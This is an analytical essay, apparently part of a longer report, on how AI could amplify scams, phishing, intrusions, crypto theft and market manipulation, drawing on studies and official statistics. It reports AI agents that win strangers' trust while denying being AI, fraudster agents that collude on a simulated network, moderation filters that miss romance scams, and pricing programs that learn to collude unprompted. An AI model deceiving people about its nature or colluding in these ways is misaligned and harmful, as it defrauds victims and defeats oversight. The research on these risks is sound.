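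Caplan's warning about world government also poses a problem for people who want to prevent AI catastrophes, some of whom favour strong global institutions to stop a dangerous race between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological growth to make a global government more likely. Such a government might restrain a reckless company or state, but if it later fell into the wrong hands, no free country would be left to oppose it or to show its citizens that they could live differently.

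## Judging scams against individuals

A scam works if one person trusts a stranger for long enough to send money, so a fraudster does not need lasting power over anyone. The political experiments described earlier tested conversations of about nine minutes, whereas some scammers spend weeks on a single victim. Almost all of that contact is text, which language models write cheaply and well.

### The stages of a romance-baiting scam

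In a romance-baiting scam, a type of authorised payment scam, the scammer builds a close relationship with the victim, romantic or platonic, and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the work behind these scams, and draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

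The interviews focused on compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates house workers and hold many of them through debt and threats of violence. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines. They divide the scam into three stages.

1. Hook. Workers message large numbers of strangers, often by pretending to have the wrong number or by using an invented dating profile. They ask about each person's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
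2. Line. For weeks or months, a worker chats with the victim in the character of somebody attractive and successful. The subject of investing comes up gradually.
3. Sinker. A senior specialist takes over and persuades the victim to invest on a platform that the syndicate controls. The platform displays false profits, and victims can often withdraw a little money at first. When they try to withdraw a large sum, the syndicate invents fees and technical faults until they run out of money or give up.

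In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the hook and line stages, following scripts and playbooks. The remaining 13 per cent, about 40 people, handled the sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical work. The split may differ in other divisions, but 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs between workers. A syndicate could therefore replace the workers at one stage without redesigning the rest of the operation.

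Labour costs also explain why scammers drop so many people early. Suppose a syndicate spends $500 of labour on each person it courts, and one in 20 eventually pays. It needs $10,000 from each paying victim to break even. If AI reduced the cost to $5 a person, it would need only $100. Scammers could then target people whose savings are now too small to interest them.

### How far scammers have automated the work

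From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders specifically about AI. All 34 they interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in messages to translate them, make them sound more fluent or upper-class, or get a draft reply based on the victim's earlier messages. At least three quarters of the insiders also described AI-made faces or voices, used for example in brief video calls to convince victims that the invented person existed.

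Fewer than 35 per cent described anything closer to automation, such as trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. The researchers knew of reports that syndicates had automated the hook stage, but no insider described a fully automated line stage or a whole scam run without human workers. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to run a model through a developer's service.

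These interviews show that scammers use AI, but not how much of the industry does. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so several may have come from the same compounds. The interviews ended in 2025, and models have become much cheaper and better since.

The insiders agreed that syndicates give the sinker stage only to senior specialists, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even if AI takes over the earlier stages. That prediction may depend too much on the limits of current models. Improvising and noticing a victim's doubts are intellectual skills, which a superintelligent system would have by definition. Syndicate bosses might still hesitate to let an AI handle their money.

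### Can an AI win a victim's trust?

To test the line stage on people, the researchers asked volunteers to text two partners for at least 15 minutes each, every day for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

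Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent did what the AI asked and 18 per cent did what the human asked. They also scored the AI higher on trust questionnaires, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in 100 such trials. Most sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI. One participant had suspected it was an AI, asked, and accepted the denial. After the researchers revealed the truth, this participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

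The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. The percentages correspond to about ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100 if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and about 18 times in 100 if none of them did.

Ten of the 32 people who began the study also left before the end. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest, not to distress. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates would fall to about 31 per cent for the AI and 13 per cent for the human. The AI's rate is still higher, but these lower rates are a better guide to real scams because bored victims stop replying.

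The trial compared an AI with beginners, who were probably less effective than real scammers. The human partners had little practice and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, while workers in the compounds have months of experience and face punishment if they miss their quotas.

The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier and told a story about helping a friend improve it. Some volunteers may have preferred the second app or found the story more natural. Having both partners recommend the same app would have removed this doubt.

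Both partners had introduced themselves as members of the study team, which probably made volunteers more likely to comply with both. A volunteer who knows that a university arranged the contact has good reason to think an app is safe. Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than sending one's savings to a stranger.

When the researchers said that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 people identified the right one, whereas guessing would have produced about 11 correct choices. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but hindsight alone would not lead people to the right answer. The AI must have left clues that people explained away until somebody suggested that a partner might be a machine, though newer models may leave fewer.

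The trial is good evidence that an AI model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week with people who had agreed to talk. It is much weaker evidence that the AI was better at this than an experienced scammer. In the political research, the AI's advantage over expert debaters depended on people reading several long messages. Victims of romance-baiting scams meet that condition, because they read every message and are eager for the next.

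### Why message filters miss these scams

Developers offer moderation filters that check text for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on conversations written by another AI model, with 250 conversations of each type. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
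|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The study's summary gives a detection rate of zero for romance baiting. The filters flagged some of these conversations, but the researchers found that every flag was for the wrong reason. In one case, a filter mistook friendly teasing about someone's awkwardness for harassment.

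The OpenAI filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations and only one ordinary chat, so its mistakes were not entirely random. However, the scam conversations lasted seven days and contained a lot of flattery, and the filter might flag a genuine couple's messages just as often.

Llama Guard did well on tax scams because those contain threats and urgent demands for money. The test conversations for romance baiting covered only the hook and line stages, in which almost every message is harmless by itself. Two of the filters also mainly check for abusive language, so they were poorly suited to detecting any kind of fraud. The researchers suggest that a system that followed the whole conversation might detect rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments, but they did not test one. It would also have to distinguish rare scams from ordinary conversations, because couples who met online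 discuss money too.

Asking the chatbot whether it is human did not help either. When the researchers set up 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, all three denied being AI every time. The discussion of developers' safeguards covers what else a company can do.

### Groups of fraudulent agents

A syndicate could also use several agents on the same victim, with some posing as satisfied investors. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on an artificial social network with 10 fraudsters and 100 ordinary users, all played by language models. The fraudsters could post, comment and send private messages, and they tried to get as many users as possible to transfer money.

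The most successful fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. They defrauded 41 per cent of the users when they could confer in private and 17 per cent when they could not. Their success rate in private chats rose with the length of the conversation, from about 11 per cent after five rounds of messages to 60 per cent after 40.

The victims matter as much as the fraudsters in such a simulation. In another test, Ren and colleagues kept the fraudsters on DeepSeek-V3 and changed only the model that played the users.

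| Model playing the users | Users defrauded |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% |

The share of victims thus fell by a factor of 11 although the fraudsters' skill had not changed. The 41 per cent figure came from the most gullible of these three models, and nobody knows which model, if any, resembles a real population. A single model also played all 100 users, so a trick that fooled one of them was likely to fool many others, even though their invented ages and personalities varied.

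The simulated users had no savings, no relatives and no bank that might delay the payment. They also met far more fraudsters than most people do. When the researchers reduced the ratio from one fraudster for every 10 users to one for every 50, the share of users defrauded fell from 12 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

The simulation is more useful for comparing tactics against the same victims. Letting the fraudsters confer more than doubled their success, a difference too large to dismiss easily. Smaller differences are less reliable, because the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded from 11 to 15 per cent of users in what appears to be the same set-up. With warning labels, for example, the share fell from 15 to 10 per cent, which might be partly chance. With a monitoring agent that removed suspicious accounts, it fell to 3 per cent.

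### Phishing and cloned voices

In phishing, a scammer sends a message posing as someone trustworthy to get the recipient to open a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. Researchers can test spear phishing more realistically than romance baiting, because they can send a message to a real inbox and count clicks without stealing anything.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. An AI agent searched the web for information on each target and wrote a personal email. Of the people who received one, 54 per cent clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for an ordinary phishing email.

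The comparison was slightly uneven because the experts wrote one email for their entire group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54 per cent is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

Larger studies support the main finding. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 9,000 people at a large university, where AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails written by communications professionals. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,700 people, starting with only their email addresses. According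 to the security company Phishing Tackle, personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

At that price, a million tailored messages would cost about $30,000. Criminals used to reserve such messages for people like finance directors because each one took time to research and write. The cost of writing no longer limits spear phishing much, although the emails still have to get past spam filters.

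Personal details make a scam more persuasive only if they are accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails written by GPT-4o and asked what they would do with each. The emails contained one to four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28 per cent the odds that a worker would choose to open the link. Three extra levels roughly double the odds, so a worker with a 20 per cent chance of choosing to open the link in the vaguest email would have about a 34 per cent chance with the most detailed one.

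But workers became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request was one a colleague would not normally make by email. They also knew that every email was fake, so the study measured stated intentions rather than behaviour. The workers had supplied the details themselves, whereas a criminal would have to find them elsewhere. More capable AI would probably make fewer mistakes in finding them, especially with purchased records of people's movements and contacts.

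Several more steps must follow a click before someone loses money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists phishing and similar impersonation as the most common complaint, with 191,561 cases. The average loss was about $1,100, compared with $118,500 for investment scams. Part of this difference comes from how complaints are classified, because a theft that begins with a phishing email may be counted in another category.

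Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's speech. In a "distress" scam, the victim gets a call that seems to come from a relative in trouble who needs money at once. The scammer does not have to spend weeks building a relationship, because the victim already trusts the person being imitated, but the scammer does need a recording of that person's voice and must know whom they would call for help.

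Victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams in 2025, according to the FBI. That is much less than the losses from investment scams, but the figure could be too high or too low. Some victims never learn that a machine produced the voice, while others may blame AI when the caller was a human actor crying on a bad line. Complaints also come only from people who noticed the fraud, so they cannot show how often a cloned voice deceives those who hear it.

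### Reading the loss figures

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025. For the first time, the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4.3 per cent of the total.

| Type of scam | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
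| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Romance-baiting scams could fit two of these categories. Many are probably counted in the investment row, which includes $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment scams. The FBI says these cryptocurrency scams manipulate victims psychologically over a long period and are run largely by Southeast Asian syndicates that use trafficked workers.

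The true share of losses involving AI is almost certainly higher than 4.3 per cent. A complaint is included in the AI count only if it contains information about AI, and the FBI believes many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. All 34 insiders whom Gressel's team asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT daily, yet only 2 per cent of reported romance losses come from complaints that mention AI.

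Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from the mix of scams, so it doesn't show that AI makes scams twice as profitable. Investment scams, which cost victims far more than other types, make up 19 per cent of the AI complaints and only 7 per cent of all complaints. Among investment scams alone, the average loss is $145,000 when the complaint mentions AI and $118,500 overall. For all other complaints, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100.

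The figures also provide little evidence that AI scams single out older people. People aged 60 and over suffered 39 per cent of the AI-related losses and 37 per cent of all losses.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) gives a much larger total of $148.2 billion. The federation, an advocacy group that is suing Meta over scam adverts, started from the FBI's figure and adjusted it for unreported crimes. In a 2017 government survey, only about 14 per cent of fraud victims had gone to law enforcement, so the federation multiplied the reported losses by 7.1 (roughly 1/0.14).

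This method assumes that the 14 per cent of victims who report a crime account for 14 per cent of the money lost. People who lose a large sum are probably more likely to report it than people who lose $50. Suppose 100 people are defrauded, 10 of $100,000 each and 90 of $1,000 each. If five of the first group and nine of the second go to the police, 14 per cent of victims have reported. But the reported losses are $509,000 out of $1,090,000, so the right multiplier is about 2.1.

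Other errors could make the estimate too low. Victims who tell only the local police may never appear in the FBI's count, and the Consumer Federation of America cites studies in which 4 or 5 per cent of victims reported, which would imply total losses of about $420 billion to $520 billion. The survey is also nearly a decade old and covered individual victims, while the FBI's total includes businesses. The $148.2 billion is best read as a sign that actual losses far exceed reported ones, not as a measurement of them.

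For AI-related fraud, the same multiplier gives $6.3 billion. By the report's own method, this is part of the $148.2 billion, although the Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes it as a further loss. Multiplying both figures by 7.1 leaves the AI share at 4.3 per cent, so it does not correct for victims who reported the crime without knowing that AI was involved.

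Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show how much AI had added to the losses. If a gang stole $1 million a year with human translators and now steals $1.1 million with a chatbot, the full $1.1 million is AI-related, but AI caused only $100,000 of it. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar gangs with and without it, or follow the same gangs as they adopted it. Reported losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, but more scammers, higher cryptocurrency prices or better reporting could also explain the rise.

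### When AI becomes cheaper than forced labour

The insiders' remark about cost can be used to estimate when syndicates might automate. If, for illustration, AI labour costs five times as much as trafficked labour for the same work, and its price falls 13-fold a year, the average that Roodman and Bye found for benchmark questions, then after *t* years AI would cost 5 ÷ 13ᵗ times as much as trafficked labour. The two would cost the same when 13ᵗ = 5, so *t* = ln 5 ÷ ln 13, which is 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months.

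Changing the starting gap affects the result less than one might expect. The last column uses the slower fall of 4.7-fold a year that Roodman and Bye found for performance levels about two years old. Those levels may be good enough for small talk.

| AI's starting cost compared with trafficked labour | Months to parity if the price falls 13-fold a year | Months to parity if it falls 4.7-fold a year |
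|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 5 times | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 times | 14.0 | 23.2 |

The calculation is more sensitive to costs that do not fall. Suppose a tenth of the AI's original cost pays for a person to check its messages. The remaining cost must then fall ninefold before the AI is as cheap as a trafficked worker, which takes about ten months at the faster rate. If checking makes up a fifth of the original cost, checking alone costs as much as the worker, and the AI never becomes cheaper.

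Gressel's team finished its interviews in 2025. If the cost gap was still fivefold at the end of that year, and everything else followed the simple example, AI became the cheaper option by August 2026. Cost may therefore no longer be the obstacle that the insiders described. Syndicates still may not have automated, since they already own compounds and control the people inside them. Some might use AI alongside these workers, and cheaper AI would not by itself free anyone. Police raids could speed up the change, because software does not need dormitories that police can raid.

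Even at parity, staffing would limit the number of scams. In the Myanmar division, 13 per cent of the staff did work other than hook and line conversations. If AI took over all those conversations at no cost and the syndicate moved all 300 people into the remaining jobs, it could run at most 7.7 times as many scams as before. To run more than that, it would have to automate the senior jobs as well or recruit more specialists.

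The supply of victims is another limit. A scam worker needs a stranger who answers, has money and will keep talking, and a thousand AI agents would compete for the same people. Somebody who receives ten affectionate wrong-number messages a week will soon stop answering them. Cheap AI would lead syndicates to target people with smaller savings and speakers of languages they now neglect, so the number of victims could grow faster than the total sum stolen.

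Syndicates also need accounts on messaging and dating services, which platforms can close. Insiders said that a profile backed by identity papers often cost $70 to $100, a price that does not fall when computing gets cheaper. Someone also has to receive the money and move it out of reach. A more persuasive AI might convince a victim to ignore a bank's warning, but it could not make a delayed payment arrive sooner, so payment holds and reimbursement rules matter even if victims can no longer tell the AI from a human.

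## Judging fraud and theft against banks, companies and markets

A company can lose as much in one fraud as hundreds of individual victims lose combined. In 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering company, sent fraudsters about $25.6 million. That is about what 216 investment scam victims would lose at the average the FBI recorded for 2025. But companies also have accountants, security staff and banks that know their habits, so a thief has more safeguards to get past.

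There are four main routes to such sums, and AI helps with each to a different degree.

| Route | Limiting step | Grade of evidence for AI | Large documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating an executive or customer | Getting an unusual payment past the checks | Seen in use | Arup, 2024: about $25.6 million |
| Breaking into financial systems | Turning access into payments that other banks accept | Break-ins seen in use; bank theft only argued | C&M Software, Brazil, 2025: at least $100 million, with a login bought from an employee |
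| Stealing cryptocurrency through software flaws | Finding a flaw in a program that holds a lot of money | Simulated | Poly Network, 2021: about $610 million, nearly all returned |
| Manipulating market prices | Capital, and how other traders react | False images seen in use; collusion simulated | JPMorgan, 2020: $920 million settlement over fake orders |

Only the Arup case is known to have depended on AI.

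### Impersonating executives and customers

The Arup employee, who worked in Hong Kong, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

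Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings and that the figures on screen mostly gave orders. Current AI could probably also answer questions, which would remove one of the few clues the employee had.

But fraud does not always require a convincing face. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian named Evaldas Rimasauskas took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook by sending forged invoices in the name of a real supplier. His requests looked like routine payments, so nobody needed to see him.

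Both frauds succeeded because nobody checked the request through a separate channel. Suppose a good deepfake raises the chance of deceiving the first employee from 20 to 60 per cent, but a second employee phones the executive on a known number and so stops 95 per cent of false requests. The fraud's chance of success then rises only from 1 to 3 per cent. But if both employees join the same fake call, the second check adds very little.

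Criminals can also imitate a bank's customers. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to pass the voice check at Lloyds Bank, and could then hear his balance and recent transactions. He tested a real system, but hearing a balance is easier than sending money to a new recipient, because banks often require another check before such a transfer.

More capable AI would help fraudsters most with preparation. It could read years of stolen email, work out who approves payments and when a large invoice is due, and write a payment request in the supplier's usual style. Fraudsters now do this by hand for a few companies at a time, but AI could do it for thousands, including small companies where one person both approves and sends payments.

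### Breaking into financial systems

Researchers have much better evidence about AI's ability to break into networks than about its ability to steal from them. The two OpenAI models that beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in its December test did so cheaply. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000, little compared with what a single successful bank theft could bring in.

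*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for much longer than it did. But the lack of a security team and the models' head start matter a great deal for a bank.

The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was there to respond to an alarm. A bank's security team can disconnect a suspicious machine or cancel a stolen password, and it has 15 hours to notice an attack that takes that long. The test cannot show how many runs would have succeeded against such a team.

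The head start let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the internet-facing machines, as a real outsider would have to. The test is therefore better evidence of what AI can do once it is inside than of whether it can break in.

The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten accounts and old software that build up in a real company. Some of these differences made the models' task harder, because old software and careless users often give attackers an easy way in. The institute thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

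Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar results from a second set of tests, which cover attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level of difficulty.

The safeguards were also off, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A criminal might instead wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking tests in 2025, with a smaller gap in a later comparison. If the lag stays under ten months, open-weight models would match these results by October 2027. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that leading models made in 2026.

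A thief who gets into a bank's network still has to get money out. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out a total of $951 million. Thirty of the orders failed, and the other five moved $101 million out of the account. Of that, $20 million came back from Sri Lanka after a misspelt name made a bank suspicious. The other $81 million, less than 9 per cent of what the thieves had tried to take, reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos.

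A language model would not have made the spelling mistake, which alone cost the thieves $20 million. A more capable system might also have copied the usual sizes, recipients and timing of the bank's past payments. It would still have needed accounts in the Philippines and people willing to collect the money.

A break-in may cost little even without AI. C&M Software connects Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment system. In 2025, one of its employees sold his login to criminals for less than $3,000, and they took about $100 million from a single client. AI that finds technical flaws gives thieves an alternative to bribery, which will matter most at institutions where staff are hard to bribe but the software is insecure.

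### Official warnings in late 2026

Attacks with AI became more common in the autumn of 2026. According to the journalist Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September.

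The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the agency found that AI agents search faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but are noisy and so easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. After the December test, it wrote more urgently in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk had changed for all organisations.

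The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had used AI against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests. Constantin (2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically and have a person approve payments. Requiring that approval would protect the money even if the attackers were already inside the organisation's systems.

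These warnings are good evidence that criminals and states use AI to break into organisations, but neither agency's warning, as reported, describes an AI emptying a bank. By September the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, had expressed concerns about frontier AI similar to the security agencies'.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Banks have reason to be cautious about using them, since a defensive agent that wrongly shut down a payment system could stop thousands of people from receiving their wages, while an attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake.

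### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Thieves would have less need to deceive employees or break into networks if they could defeat the cryptography that protects payments. Banks use encryption to keep messages secret and digital signatures to prove who sent an instruction. Someone who could forge a bank's signature might be able to send payment orders that looked genuine.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods based on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems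 to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement also gives no indication of how much computing power an attack would need, so outsiders cannot judge how close the findings are to a practical theft.

Whether a weakness in a cryptographic method makes an attack practical depends on the size of the weakness. Suppose breaking a key should take 2¹²⁸ steps, and a discovery reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers would consider that a disaster for the method, because an attack would take about 270 million times fewer steps. But a machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the discovery reduced the work to 2⁷⁰ steps, the same machine would need about 20 minutes.

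The Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a method widely used in online finance whose security depends on how hard it is to factor a 617-digit number. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), a summary of that report, attributes the claim to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. It adds that there is no public evidence that the findings can reveal the private keys of Bitcoin wallets.

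Bitcoin uses another branch of mathematics, elliptic curves, for its signatures. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the joint statement leaves open whether that mathematics is affected. It also reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but that in a statement issued with two other agencies the same day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but exploiting the flaws would take time.

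In July, Anthropic had already reported two cryptographic attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says neither affected any system in use. The December findings are more serious because they concern cryptography that people rely on now.

AI has found real weaknesses, but theft that exploits them remains hypothetical. How plausible it is depends on whether other laboratories or governments find the same weaknesses before banks replace their old systems. Banks that cannot easily update their equipment will remain exposed longest.

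### Stealing cryptocurrency through software flaws

Cryptocurrency is the easiest target for a system that is good at finding flaws. Much of it is held in smart contracts, programs that store money and pay it out by fixed rules. These programs run on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, and anyone can read the code of many of them. If a flaw lets a stranger withdraw the money, the thief can take it without an employee approving the payment or a bank carrying it out.

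In August 2021 a hacker used such a flaw to take about $610 million from Poly Network, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, and then returned nearly all of it. In February 2025 North Korean hackers instead tampered with the software that staff at the exchange Bybit used to approve transfers. The staff authorised a different transaction from the routine one shown on their screens, and the hackers took about $1.5 billion, the largest known cryptocurrency theft as of 2025.

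*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Xiao, Killian and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Anthropic, tested how well AI can find flaws in smart contracts. All the attacks ran on simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost money. At least one of ten models reproduced a working theft for 207 of 405 contracts that real thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025.

The researchers also gave two models 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, which would have yielded $3,694 if exploited. For GPT-5, the search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 a contract, so the profit would have been only $218. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, as in the earlier examples, the same search would cost $267 and the profit would rise to about $3,400.

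That is still a small sum for searching almost 3,000 contracts, because contracts with both a flaw and a lot of money are rare, and cheaper AI cannot make them more common. A thief might do better by targeting the few hundred contracts that hold the most money, though their owners have usually paid for careful inspections. Models have also improved a great deal since the study and would probably find flaws that GPT-5 missed.

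Contract owners can run the same search. A developer can check one contract before publication for little more than a dollar, while a thief has to search thousands. Existing contracts are the greater problem because many can't be changed. Thieves with a superintelligent system could therefore cause a burst of thefts from old contracts. The number of later thefts would depend on how many developers failed to check new ones with comparable AI.

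### Moving market prices

A market manipulator causes a price to move and profits from trades placed beforehand. The simplest method is to spread false news. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, caused a much smaller dip.

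AI makes it easy to produce convincing fake documents, recordings and images, but they deceive people only until someone checks them. News about AI can also move prices. Bitcoin fell sharply after the US government's warning about cryptography on 2 December, and a forged statement from one of the companies might have moved it too. To profit, the forger would have had to bet on the fall beforehand, leaving a record with a broker or an exchange.

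Coordinated trading needs capital. Studies of many markets find that the effect of a large order on the price grows roughly with the square root of its size:

price change ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

If a share typically moves 2 per cent a day and has $100 million of daily trading, buying $1 million of it raises the price by about 0.2 per cent, and buying $25 million raises it by about 1 per cent. Raising it by 4 per cent would take $400 million of buying. When the manipulator sells, the price falls again, so the scheme makes money only if other people have bought in the meantime.

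Manipulators therefore try to fool other traders. In spoofing, they place large orders that they intend to cancel, so that others see demand that doesn't exist. JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million in 2020 because its traders had spoofed the markets for precious metals and US government bonds for years. AI could spread such orders over many accounts and vary their pattern, and it could hold thousands of private conversations to persuade small investors to buy. The exchange would still have a record of every order, and regulators could use AI to search these records for accounts that trade together.

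#### Learned collusion between trading programs

Programs can also learn to keep prices away from their competitive level without being instructed to. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. They simulated two competing companies that used separate programs to set prices. The programs could not communicate, and each received only the prices from the previous round.

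Each program used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*, of how profitable each price will be in each situation, and updates the estimate after every round:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *s* is the previous round's prices, *a* the price just chosen and π the profit it earned. The last term is the program's highest estimate of the value of the new situation, *s′*, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The learning rate, α, sets how far one round changes the estimate. At first the programs often choose prices at random, but over time they rely more on their estimates.

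To measure collusion, the researchers compared the programs' profit with two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the programs earn as much as a monopolist would. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. If a company would earn $100 under competition and $150 under monopoly, a score of 0.8 means it earns $140.

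The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how human cartels keep their members from undercutting one another.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applied the same approach to trading. In its simulation, the programs have some information about an asset's true value. A program that trades heavily on this information reveals it through the price and reduces all the programs' profits, so collusion in this market means trading less. The programs learned to do this and earned more than they would have under competition.

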